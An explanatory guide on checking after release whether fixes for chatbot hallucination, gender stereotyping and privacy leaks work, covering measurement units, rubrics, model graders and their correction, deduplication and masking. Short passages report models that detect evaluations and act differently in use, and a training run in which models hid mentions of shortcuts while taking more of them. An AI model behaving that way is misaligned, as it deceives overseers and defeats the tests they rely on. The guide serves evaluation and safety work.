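# Checking after release that fixes for chatbot hallucination, gender bias and privacy leaks work

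## The three failures and why tests before release do not settle them

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language, usually through a text box on a website or in an app. Companies, universities and governments now run chatbots for the public, and these chatbots keep stating false things as fact, treating people according to gender stereotypes, and exposing personal data. Operators respond with fixes that range from retraining the underlying model to putting a warning under the text box. Applying a fix does not show that it worked. Verification means gathering evidence that a particular fix has reduced a particular failure in the chatbot people actually use.

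### The parts of a chatbot

A modern chatbot is built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train the model by running it over enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate step, system integration, in which developers combine a model with other software, such as content filters and a user interface, to produce a chatbot.

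System instructions are text that the operator writes and the chatbot's software places before every conversation. Retrieval fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to answer from. A filter checks the user's message or the model's answer and can block or alter it. The deployed configuration is the exact combination of model version, instructions, documents, filters and settings that users use.

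In an invented example with invented figures, a university runs a help chatbot that handles one million turns a month, where a turn is one message from a user together with the answer. The university rents its model from a vendor, writes its own instructions, and connects the chatbot to the student handbook and, for students who log in, to some of their own records. At this volume, a failure in one turn out of 1,000 means 1,000 failures a month, and a failure in one out of 100,000 still means ten.

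### Kinds of failure that need different tests

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a chatbot presents as fact. *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024) describes how Air Canada had to refund a passenger after its chatbot misstated the airline's ticket policy. The airline argued that the correct rule appeared elsewhere on its website. The tribunal replied that a customer could not be expected to know which parts of the site were more accurate than others.

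Hallucination covers two kinds of mistake. A chatbot can contradict the world, as when it tells a student that the library opened in 1850 when it opened in 1920. It can also depart from a document it was given, as when the handbook page gives the deadline as 1 March and the chatbot answers 1 May. Checking the second kind requires only the page and the answer, while checking the first requires outside sources. A statement can also be true but have no support in the handbook. In one of the datasets used in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026), a true statement counts as a hallucination if the supplied text does not support it. An operator has to decide beforehand whether to count such statements.

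Researchers use different terms for types of hallucination, and sometimes define the same term differently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, clearly separates "factuality" hallucinations (against world knowledge) from "faithfulness" hallucinations (against the instruction or the supplied material). Other researchers use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but disagree on what these mean. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary of an article about Paris that adds the claim that Paris has Europe's largest rainforest. It classes this as an extrinsic hallucination because the article never mentioned a rainforest. Agnimo and colleagues define anything that the supplied text fails to support as intrinsic, so they would call the same claim intrinsic. Readers can therefore learn little from a published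 "extrinsic hallucination rate" until they look up the definition behind it.

The difference matters for detection. Agnimo and colleagues tested how well 46 methods of estimating a model's uncertainty detected hallucinations, on four tasks and three models. The estimates were often only weakly linked to hallucination, and the ranking of the methods changed substantially from task to task. The models were small and old (Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 2), so the scores may not apply to current systems. Even so, a detector that works on handbook answers may not work on general knowledge.

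A harmful stereotype is a difference in answers to otherwise identical requests that reflects a demeaning or limiting belief about a group. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a chatbot that receives the same query from Mary and John but advises Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. The study distinguishes fairness towards the user, which it calls first-person fairness, from fairness towards third parties, such as applicants whose résumés a system ranks.

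Users have trouble noticing when a chatbot stereotypes them, because each user sees only one answer, which can look like sensible advice on its own. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent 86,000 queries about job negotiations to language models, varying the candidate's gender while keeping qualifications the same. In the larger of their two experiments, only first names and pronouns signalled gender. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the narrowest, at $1,594. The models also ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, although no prompt mentioned a family.

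Chatbots can also stereotype the people they write about. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) examines what happens to the roles and traits in bedtime stories when a parent asks for a story for "my son" instead of "my daughter". To test whether a chatbot stereotypes its user, an evaluator changes the user and compares the advice. Finding stereotypes in the stories requires counting who does what, and they can appear even when the chatbot knows nothing about the user.

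A privacy leak is an answer or product fault that reveals personal data to someone with no right to it. Three quite different faults produce one:

- The model recalls the data from training. A user types a stranger's name and the chatbot recites an address that appeared in the training text. The ability to reproduce such passages is memorisation.
- The chatbot takes the data from connected files. A student asks about exam rules, and retrieval fetches a spreadsheet of classmates' marks from a folder with careless permissions.
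- The software shows the data to the wrong user. One student opens the chat window and finds another student's conversation.

Testers can look for leaks of training data by prompting the model for text that they know was in that data. To check whether the chatbot shows people files they have no right to see, testers can log in as users with different rights and ask for each other's files. Questioning the model will not reliably find a leak caused by how the website handles accounts, because the model may have answered correctly.

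### Where a fix can sit

*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) sorts the causes and remedies of hallucination by stage: data, training and answer generation. Stanley and Lettie instead follow a message through a running chatbot and find six points where an operator can step in. The table below combines the two views, with examples from the invented university.

| Where the fix sits | What changes | Example | What can still go wrong |
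|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Training text and reference documents | Delete outdated fee tables and students' personal details | The model may fill the gaps with guesses |
| Training | The model's weights | Reward "I don't know" over a wrong guess | The model may decline questions that it could answer |
| Retrieval | The documents that reach the model | Search the current handbook before each answer | The search may miss the right page or fetch a private file |
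| Instructions | The standing text before each conversation | Tell the model to ignore gender in career advice | The model may not comply every time |
| Output filter | The answer, after the model has written it | Block answers that contain student ID numbers | Personal details may take a form that the filter misses |
| Interface | What the user sees around the answer | Show the handbook page beside the answer | The answer is as likely to be false as before |

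Stanley and Lettie also list checks on the user's message, ready-made replies to high-stakes questions, and staff review before an answer goes out. An operator that rents its model usually cannot control how the model is trained or on what data, so the university must rely on the other measures.

Retrieval, which connects the chatbot to more files, is a common remedy for hallucination, but it also creates a new way for private data to leak. If a check counts only false answers, the fix could appear successful even though the chatbot has become worse at protecting private data.

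Interface fixes raise a different problem. New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023, and Stanley and Lettie report that it later gave answers that conflicted with the city's own policies on basic topics. The city added a disclaimer and began describing the launch as a period of testing. A disclaimer doesn't make wrong answers less frequent, though it might make people more careful, a useful effect that could be measured.

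### What a passed test leaves open

Most operators test before release, and they should. The trouble is how little a pass proves about the months that follow.

The most obvious limit of tests before release is coverage. Suppose the university asks its chatbot 1,000 test questions. A chatbot that leaks in one turn out of a thousand will pass with no leaks about 37% of the time, and will then leak 1,000 times a month. This generously assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones. Small changes in wording can also change a result. Eloundou and colleagues describe a request about "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. The mix of education and engineering projects in ChatGPT's answers differed with the user's name. The difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the request, so testing only the second wording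 would have missed it.

The measured rate of bias also depends heavily on what people ask for, and before release an operator can only guess at that. In the same study, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of answer pairs over random English prompts, but the rate for the older ChatGPT-3.5-turbo was above 2% when the task was to write a story. Standard tests do not predict behavior in realistic use very well. *Once Upon a Bias* cites a 2025 finding of no significant correlation between standard bias metrics and measures taken on realistic long-form tasks, including bedtime stories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has similar evidence on factual errors. Models that developers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close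 to those of more reliable models. In a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions.

A chatbot's answers to the same question also vary from one attempt to the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* by asking 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, six times each. The questions formed 136 families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but the researchers computed that these models would get a whole family right, with all four variants correct on four tries each, 85.8% of the time on average.

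That drop is smaller than it would be if errors were independent. A 2% error rate would then leave only about 72% of families with all 16 answers right. The errors are therefore concentrated in a minority of questions. A tester who asks each question once can miss these, so repeating and rewording questions is worth the extra effort. The percentages do not apply to a help desk, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers concerned visual perception.

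Passing a test is even weaker evidence that a fix works if the model can detect that it is being tested. Researchers have found that some models can detect evaluations, so those models may behave differently in ordinary use.

Finally, the chatbot may change after it passes its tests. *Humanity's First Exam* used Gemini 3.5 Flash in writing its questions but had to leave it out of the final evaluation, because Google had retired it and routed its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The same could happen to the model behind the invented university's chatbot. The university's documents can change too, even when its policies don't. Stanley and Lettie note that as a retrieval database grows, the search becomes less likely to find all the most relevant documents, and the model becomes more likely to misreport them or make things up. Adding a few hundred harmless pages to the handbook could therefore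 undo a fix, even if nobody changed the fix itself.

### Monitoring and its immaturity

Most people in the field propose to keep measuring after release as the remedy. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters at least partial working operation. They define "monitoring" as "any type of measurement", potentially continuous, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. They limit the scope to the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, which leaves out effects on society or the economy.

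The definition is broad, and verification is a narrower task within it. The university is monitoring if it counts wrong answers every month. To attribute a fall in the count to a fix, it also needs a comparison, such as the rate before the fix or the rate among users who do not yet have it.

Rao and colleagues found that "best practices, validated methodologies, and common terminology" for monitoring are still nascent. They reviewed 87 papers and drew on three workshops, held in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Their report describes what practitioners lack and worry about, and does not test monitoring methods against each other. Tools have changed since the workshops, but the gaps are basic. When NIST (2026) announced the report on 9 March, it listed open questions that included how often to monitor and how to balance automated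 and human checks. An operator that wants to verify a fix has no settled procedure to copy, and will have to show that its chosen measure tracks the failure.

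## Stating what a fix should achieve and who judges it

The claim "we fixed hallucination" can't be tested because it doesn't specify which statements count as hallucinations, whose conversations matter or how many wrong answers the operator will still accept. To make it testable, an operator has to settle six things before the fix goes in: the failure, the population of conversations, the unit to count, the baseline, the required reduction and a limit on side effects.

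The invented university might commit to the following three statements, again with invented figures:

- Hallucination: "Among answers to questions about dates, fees and rules that the current handbook covers, the share with at least one claim that the handbook contradicts or does not support will fall from 4% to 2% or less. The chatbot will decline at most 1 percentage point more of these questions than before."
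- Gender stereotypes: "Among requests for advice on courses, careers and pay, each sent once under a typically male first name and once under a typically female one, the share of answer pairs that show a harmful stereotype will fall from 1% to 0.3% or less. The chatbot will still answer correctly at least 95% of questions in which gender matters, such as those about maternity leave."
- Privacy leaks: "Among requests in which a logged-in test student asks for another student's records, the share of answers that reveal any of them will fall from 2% to below 0.1%. Students who ask for their own records will still get them at least 98% of the time."

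The choice of population can change the rate more than the fix does. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) presents AuthenHallu, a benchmark built from 400 real conversations that people had with 25 language models in 2023. Human annotators found hallucinations in 31.4% of the answers, but the rate was 60% for mathematics and 60% for dates and calendars. Those models are long out of date, but a help desk's overall rate could still fall without a fix if its students ask mostly about deadlines in September and mostly about library hours in November. For this reason, the university's first statement covers only dates, fees and rules. If 200,000 of its million monthly turns qualify, the baseline is 8,000 faulty answers a month and the target is 4,000.

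The population in the privacy statement is artificial, because real students seldom ask for each other's records. The 2% therefore measures how well the chatbot resists such requests, not how often it leaks in ordinary use. The target is above zero because no finite number of tests can prove that a chatbot never leaks. Even showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests in a row without a leak.

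Limits on side effects need as much care as targets, since a chatbot that declines every question never hallucinates. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test of short factual questions without web access. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined about 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined about 52%. This looks like an excellent trade, because wrong answers fell by 49 points and correct answers by only 2, but tracking refusals alone would make it look like a serious failure. The refusals worth limiting are those on questions the chatbot could have answered, so the university counts refusals only where the handbook has the answer.

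Because retrieval can open new leaks, the university should also retest the privacy statement whenever it connects more files.

### What to count

An operator can count wrong claims, wrong answers, conversations with something wrong in them, or people harmed. The choice can greatly change the size of the measured improvement, as figures OpenAI published in August 2025 show. The models compared are now only of historical interest, but few companies have published the same comparison in several units.

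OpenAI compared GPT-4o with its replacement, gpt-5-main, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on. The first three rows below are OpenAI's own figures, and the last is calculated from them.

| Measure | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims, as a share of all claims | 12.9% | 9.6% | −26% |
| Responses with at least one major error | 20.6% | 11.6% | −44% |
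| Correct claims per response | 6.8 | 5.9 | −13% |
| Incorrect claims per response (calculated) | 1.0 | 0.6 | −38% |

Hallucination fell by 26%, 38% or 44%, depending on the measure. Part of the gap between the 26% and the 44% arises because the first is based on the share of incorrect claims, including minor errors, while the second is based on the share of responses with major errors. A university that promised to "cut hallucinations by 40%" could report success or failure from the same set of answers.

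On average, the new model's answers contained 13% fewer correct statements, a drop that is easy to overlook. The averages don't show whether the missing statements mattered. Their loss may be harmless if they were true but irrelevant facts that GPT-4o had used as padding. But if the new model left out the second of two deadlines, the user is worse off, and neither error rate would reflect the omission.

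They do allow a rough estimate of how much of the improvement came from saying less. The total number of claims per response, correct and incorrect, fell from about 7.8 to 6.5, or 16%. If the new model had made errors at GPT-4o's rate, its shorter answers alone would have cut incorrect claims per response by 16%. Better accuracy accounts for the rest of the 38% drop. OpenAI's larger models did better. Between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, the share of claims that were incorrect fell from 12.7% to 4.5%, while correct claims per response fell only from 7.7 to 7.2. Evidently, errors can be reduced substantially without a comparable loss of content. The university could guard against such a loss by listing the facts that a complete answer to each test question must contain, and checking that they are still there after the fix.

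Longer answers can offset gains in the accuracy of individual claims. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that individual claims from GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those from GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. As a hypothetical example, if 10% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, an answer with five claims has a 41% chance of containing at least one error. If the error rate falls to 7.7% but the answer grows to seven claims, the chance rises to 43%.

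The GPT-5.5 result can't be compared with the figures from 2025 to infer a trend, because the 2026 test used conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are especially prone to hallucination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports hallucination for cases flagged by users. These tests are useful for comparing two models on hard cases, but they do not measure how often models hallucinate in ordinary use.

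The hallucination rate also depends on whether answers or whole conversations are counted. In AuthenHallu, where every conversation has exactly two answers, 31.4% of answers but 40.8% of conversations contained a hallucination. If hallucinations were spread randomly across answers, about 53% of conversations would have had one. Instead, both answers contained one in 88 of the 163 affected conversations, so a minority of users got a large share of the hallucinations. A fix could lower the rate per answer by preventing only the second hallucination in those 88 conversations, which would leave just as many users misinformed.

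For the handbook questions, the answer seems the right unit to count, because a student usually acts on one answer and a single wrong date in it is enough to cause harm. Privacy leaks should also be counted by the number of people exposed, because a single answer that displays a spreadsheet of 200 classmates' marks exposes 200 people.

### Rubrics and human labels

Whoever decides whether each answer fails needs a written rubric, meaning rules that two strangers could apply to the same answer with the same result. The university's rubric for hallucination would need a rule, for instance, that a claim fails if the handbook page in force that day does not support it, even if the claim is true. It would also need rules for hedged statements such as "I think the deadline is 1 May" (which should count as claims, since students will act on them) and for approximations such as "about £50" when the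 fee is £48, as well as a separate label for refusals. Nobody thinks of all these cases in advance, so a sensible routine is to label a hundred or so answers, add the disputed cases to the rubric and start again.

Two people should label each answer independently, without knowing whether it came from before or after the fix. Staff who spent a month on a fix will tend to judge its output leniently. Shuffling old and new answers together and removing version names hides which is which and takes little effort.

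The usual summary of how well two labellers agree, the percentage of answers on which they match, flatters them when failures are rare. Suppose each labeller marks 6% of answers as failing. Even if both of them picked those answers at random, they would agree about 89% of the time, because most answers would get a pass from both. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, removes this effect:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

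If the two labellers agree on 94% of answers and would agree on 88.7% by chance, kappa is (0.94 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.47. Their agreement is therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect.

Even trained people find it hard to label hallucinations consistently. Three annotators with computing degrees independently labelled the first 200 conversations in AuthenHallu. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.591, which Ren and colleagues describe as moderate. The lead annotator settled the disagreements. A single annotator then labelled the other 200 conversations, which make up half of the benchmark. The university's task should be easier than judging open-ended chat, because its labellers have a handbook to check against.

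### Checking a model grader

People cannot read 200,000 answers a month, so operators increasingly use another language model to grade them. For one set of tests in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI's grader first listed all the factual claims in a response that were relevant to the prompt. It then took the claims in batches of ten, searched the web and marked each one as true, false or unsure.

OpenAI also used a model grader with web access to calculate the figures for production traffic. To check the grader, people independently assessed claims it had extracted, and they agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI's staff then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people had.

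This evidence is useful, and more than most operators offer, but it has gaps. OpenAI gives raw agreement, not agreement beyond chance. If about 13% of claims are wrong, a grader that passed every claim would be right about 87% of the time, so 75% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing which mistakes make up the other 25%. The humans saw only claims that the grader had picked out, so the comparison cannot reveal errors in sentences that the grader skipped. Inspecting only the disagreements also cannot reveal errors that both the humans and the grader missed. Still, the inspection gives good reason not to treat human labels as the truth, since a person with five minutes and no search engine may well be a weaker judge than the grader.

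Model graders did much worse on AuthenHallu. Ren and colleagues asked six open-weight models, without web access, whether each answer contained a hallucination. The best F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations found with the share of flagged answers that did contain one, was 63.9%. Gemma 3 27B found the most hallucinations but still missed 28% of them. A majority vote among several models did not beat the best single model, probably because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Giving a grader the earlier part of the conversation hurt more often than it helped.

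These graders are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and an operator should expect better from a current model that can search, but the choice of grader still affects the measurement. Calculations from the published scores show that Gemma 3 27B flagged 42% of the 800 answers and Mistral 7B flagged 14%, compared with a true rate of 31% according to the human labels. An operator that changed graders between the baseline and the retest could therefore make an improvement appear or disappear without changing the chatbot.

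To validate a grader properly, the university needs to measure its sensitivity and specificity on a set of answers that people have labelled. Sensitivity is the share of failing answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 for a fairly simple task, deciding whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and compared its decisions with 164 labelled pairs. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs, a sensitivity of 87%, and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 97%.

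### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Once the university knows both numbers, it can correct the rate that the grader reports. The flagged answers are a mixture of failures that the grader caught and acceptable answers that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

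Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders and adds a way to calculate the uncertainty. The formula only works if the grader does better than guessing, because its denominator is zero when the grader flags good and bad answers equally often. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also assumes a grader that does better than guessing.

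Suppose the university's grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. It flags 6% of handbook answers before the fix and 5% after it, a fall of one sixth. Correcting for the grader's errors gives failure rates of 0.03 / 0.77 = 3.9% before and 0.02 / 0.77 = 2.6% after, a fall of one third.

Counts for 1,000 answers show why. Before the fix, 39 answers fail. The grader catches 31 of them and also flags 29 acceptable answers, for 60 flags in all. After the fix, 26 fail. The grader catches 21 of them and still flags 29 acceptable answers, for 50 flags in all. Because the number of false alarms doesn't change, flags fall by only a sixth while real failures fall by a third. The fix is an improvement, but the failure rate is still 2.6%, and the university promised 2% or less.

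The precision of the corrected rates depends on how many labelled answers were used to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity. If the university estimated specificity from 200 acceptable answers, that alone would leave the 3.9% uncertain by about 3 percentage points in either direction, according to Lee and colleagues' formula. With 1,000 acceptable answers, the margin would shrink to about 1.3 points. Estimating sensitivity from 100 failing answers would contribute a margin of only 0.4 points. So when failures are rare, most of the labelling should go to acceptable answers, which show how often the grader raises false alarms. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten answers of each kind to decide how to divide the rest.

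The correction is nearly useless for very rare failures. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds that most of the error then comes from false alarms. If one turn in 10,000 leaks personal data, a grader with 97% specificity wrongly flags about 300 turns for every real leak. The university can use such a grader to narrow the search, but people must then read what it flags. Graders for harmful stereotypes have the same problem, because such stereotypes are rare in ordinary requests.

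The difference between two corrected rates is more dependable than either rate alone because the false-alarm term cancels. The fall is the observed 1 point divided by 0.77, or 1.3 points. The term cancels only if the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes, equally often, on the old and new answers, and a fix can easily break that assumption.

Suppose the fix makes the chatbot cite a handbook page in every answer, and the grader is more likely to pass a failed answer if it has a citation. The grader's sensitivity drops from 80% to 50%, while the true failure rate stays at 3.9%. The grader now flags 4.8% of answers. The university, still using the old 80%, calculates a true rate of 2.4% and wrongly announces that failures have fallen by more than a third. The flagged rate is almost the same as in the successful case, so the grader's output alone can't show whether the fix worked.

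*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this happens with real graders. The study scores a grader by adding sensitivity and specificity and subtracting 1, so a perfect grader scores 1 and one no better than chance scores 0. The university's grader scores 0.77. On biology exam questions, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. A comparison that assumed the grader was equally accurate for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. In Fiedler's simulations, the corrected comparison was worse than the uncorrected one when grader accuracy differed enough between models.

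The remedy is to have people label a sample of answers from before the fix and another from after it, and to calculate the grader's accuracy separately for each. This brings back much of the human labelling that a model grader was meant to avoid. Fiedler accepts the extra work because an operator needs labels from both versions even to find out whether one set would have been enough. The labelled answers should also come from the traffic that the statement covers, since a grader that does well on a convenient set of easy examples may do badly on the awkward questions where most failures occur.

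When OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 Thinking on representative ChatGPT prompts, GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations was causing false alarms, possibly at different rates for the two models, and said it would investigate.

### When the rate falls but the failure remains

A misleading fall in errors can also have causes other than the grader. Students who got bad answers in October may stop asking by November, which removes the hardest questions from the sample. A chatbot may also replace a wrong date with "deadlines vary, so check with your department", which is not false but doesn't help the student. If the rubric does not count that as a refusal, the reply won't count towards the university's limit on side effects.

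A fix and its grader can also miss the same harm. If the university blocks answers that contain student ID numbers and then searches its logs for those numbers, it will find none, while names and marks continue to leak. The grader has to detect the harm by a different method from the filter.

Training a model against a measure carries a similar risk, because the model may learn to remove the signs of a failure but not the failure itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small experimental run in which training pressure on a model's written reasoning reduced mentions of shortcuts by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%.

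A failure rate of zero deserves the most suspicion. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a grader for chatbots that carry out transactions and finds that it detected only about a fifth of the fault patterns. In one batch of conversations, it flagged nothing. No formula can correct the results of a grader that flags nothing, so people can find out what it missed only by reading a random sample of the answers it passed.

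## Cleaning the data a chatbot learns from and looks up

After fixing the text that a chatbot learns from or looks up, developers need to inspect the data to show that it was cleaned properly, and separately test the chatbot to show that its behaviour changed. The chatbot can fail its test even if the data passes inspection. For example, a model trained on data with every exact duplicate removed can still recite passages from it.

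### Who can clean what

The invented university cannot edit the training text of the model it rents, and vendors may say little about how well they clean that text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) mentions "advanced data filtering processes" that reduce personal information in the training data, but doesn't say how much of that information they find or miss. A university that rents such a model can only test its answers.

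The university does control the documents its chatbot looks up, its logs of past conversations and any fine-tuning data (examples used to train the rented model further). Logs can easily become fine-tuning data, so an address that a student typed in March could be in the model's weights by June.

### Removing duplicate passages

Models memorise mainly text that appears repeatedly in their training data. Each time training reaches a passage, it adjusts the weights to make that exact wording a little more likely, and after enough repetitions the model can reproduce the passage word for word. The effect grows faster than the number of copies. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one.

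Web text contains many repeated passages. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word sentence appeared 61,036 times in C4, a widely used training set. The paper presents two tools for removing such repeats. One finds exact matches by joining all the documents together and sorting every possible ending of the combined text alphabetically, which puts identical passages next to each other. It then removes repeats of at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words).

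The near-duplicate method catches pages that differ only in a name or a date. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and measures the similarity of two documents as the share of all their runs that appears in both. Comparing every pair in full would take too long, so the method compares short numerical summaries. With the settings Lee and colleagues chose, it selects a pair with similarity s for closer inspection with probability 1 − (1 − s^20)^450. That is 99.5% for a similarity of 0.8, but 30% for 0.7 and 2% for 0.6, so the method misses most moderately similar pages.

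Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the original C4 and on each cleaned version, then had each model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt. After one pass through the data, 1.9% of the tokens generated by the original model were in stretches of 50 or more tokens copied from the training set. Removing near-duplicates from the data reduced this share to 0.19%, and removing exact duplicates reduced it to 0.14%. The models trained on cleaned data predicted unseen text about as well as the original model or better.

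Other researchers tested models from the same experiment and got different reductions. Kandpal and colleagues counted distinct copied passages of 400 characters and found about 20 times fewer after deduplication. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that, for passages that had appeared fewer than 35 times in the original data, exact deduplication cut the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2%, a factor of three. A claim that deduplication cuts memorisation "tenfold" therefore means little unless readers know how memorisation was measured.

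These tools leave behind many altered copies, which also contribute to memorisation. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) planted artificial 100-token passages, along with altered copies, in the training data of four small models. A copy with 10 tokens replaced contributed 60% to 65% as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced contributed 13% to 19% as much. They then examined SlimPajama, a public training set whose makers had already removed near-duplicate documents. Passages with 1,000 exact copies had about 4,000 more copies within 14 edits. Removing exact repeats of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 altered copies within 20 edits. Shilov and colleagues picked heavily repeated passages, which models are most likely to memorise, so most text will have far fewer copies.

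Deduplication also doesn't protect a fact that appears in many different wordings. For *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted biographies into training data up to 256 times each, and also trained models on paraphrases of them. Given only a person's name, the larger model recovered personal details more accurately after many paraphrases than after the same number of exact copies. Shilov and colleagues found that paraphrases contributed only 13% to 34% as much as exact copies, but they measured memory for a particular wording, while Wei and colleagues tested whether the model knew the facts. The facts matter more for privacy, and removing them requires masking.

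To check that deduplication worked, the university should search the cleaned data with a looser matching method than the one used to clean it, because a log with no exact duplicates could still contain many near-copies. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, among 13,197 real chatbot prompts, exact matching found 5.81% duplicates and near-matching found 31.32%.

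Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) provide a design worth copying for the behaviour check in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*. They trained a classifier to predict which passages a model would memorise during fine-tuning, removed the riskiest 10% and fine-tuned the model on the rest. They then gave it the first 50 tokens of each passage and counted how often it reproduced the next 50 exactly. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy of the model after removing a random 10%.

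| Fine-tuning data | Memorised, full data | Random 10% removed | Riskiest 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 3.72% | 3.65% | 1.87% |
| Mathematics web pages | 0.86% | 0.85% | 0.01% |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.87% | 4.54% | 2.90% |

The control matters most for conversations, the data closest to what the university holds. Memorisation of conversations fell by 40% compared with training on the full data, but by 36% compared with the random removal, because training on less data alone helped slightly. Accuracy on five standard benchmarks changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. Most of these results come from single runs on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Since Borkar and colleagues also found that larger models memorise more, the university would have to repeat the test on its own model.

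Deduplication can remove useful knowledge too. Lee and colleagues did not investigate its harms, but warned that models rely on memorised text to answer factual questions without looking them up, and that text crediting a source often repeats across documents. Deleting the repeats could leave a model that can reproduce a quotation but not name who said it. An operator should therefore also test whether the model still recalls the facts it is meant to keep.

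### Finding and masking personal data

Masking replaces personal details with placeholders such as PERSON or EMAIL. Software finds these details in two main ways. Pattern matching works well for identifiers with a fixed format, such as two letters followed by six digits. Entity recognisers are models that use context to label words as names, places or dates, so they can find names that aren't on any list. Presidio, a widely used open-source tool from Microsoft, uses both.

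Suppose the university's logs contain one million identifiers and its tool finds 95% of them (its recall). The tool masks 950,000 and leaves 50,000. If the misses are independent, a student whose details appear ten times has only a 60% chance of having all ten masked.

The tool's misses are unlikely to be spread evenly across types of identifier. If 900,000 of the identifiers are email addresses that the tool finds 99% of the time, and the other 100,000 are home addresses that it finds 59% of the time, overall recall is still 95%. But 41,000 of the 50,000 missed identifiers are home addresses, so the university should report recall for each type.

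To measure recall, people have to mark the identifiers in a random sample of the original text without seeing what the tool found. If the tool caught 950 of 1,000 identifiers in the sample, the university can estimate that about 36,000 to 64,000 remain in the full logs.

A recall of 95% is optimistic for unfamiliar or difficult text. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a language model used as a detector had a recall of 91.7% on familiar text and 78.7% on unfamiliar text. It missed 22.3% of people's names in the unfamiliar text. Presidio found every US social security number in both sets. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on synthetic records in 25 languages. For the most sensitive details, such as religion, criminal offences and dates of birth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%, OpenAI's Privacy Filter 57% and Presidio 7%. For partial mentions, such as initials or the last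 four digits of a number, Claude found 84% and Presidio 2%.

Vats and colleagues deliberately made their records varied, and Presidio would probably do better on English help-desk logs. Still, the results suggest using patterns to find student numbers and a language model to find details with no fixed format, then testing the combination on the university's own text.

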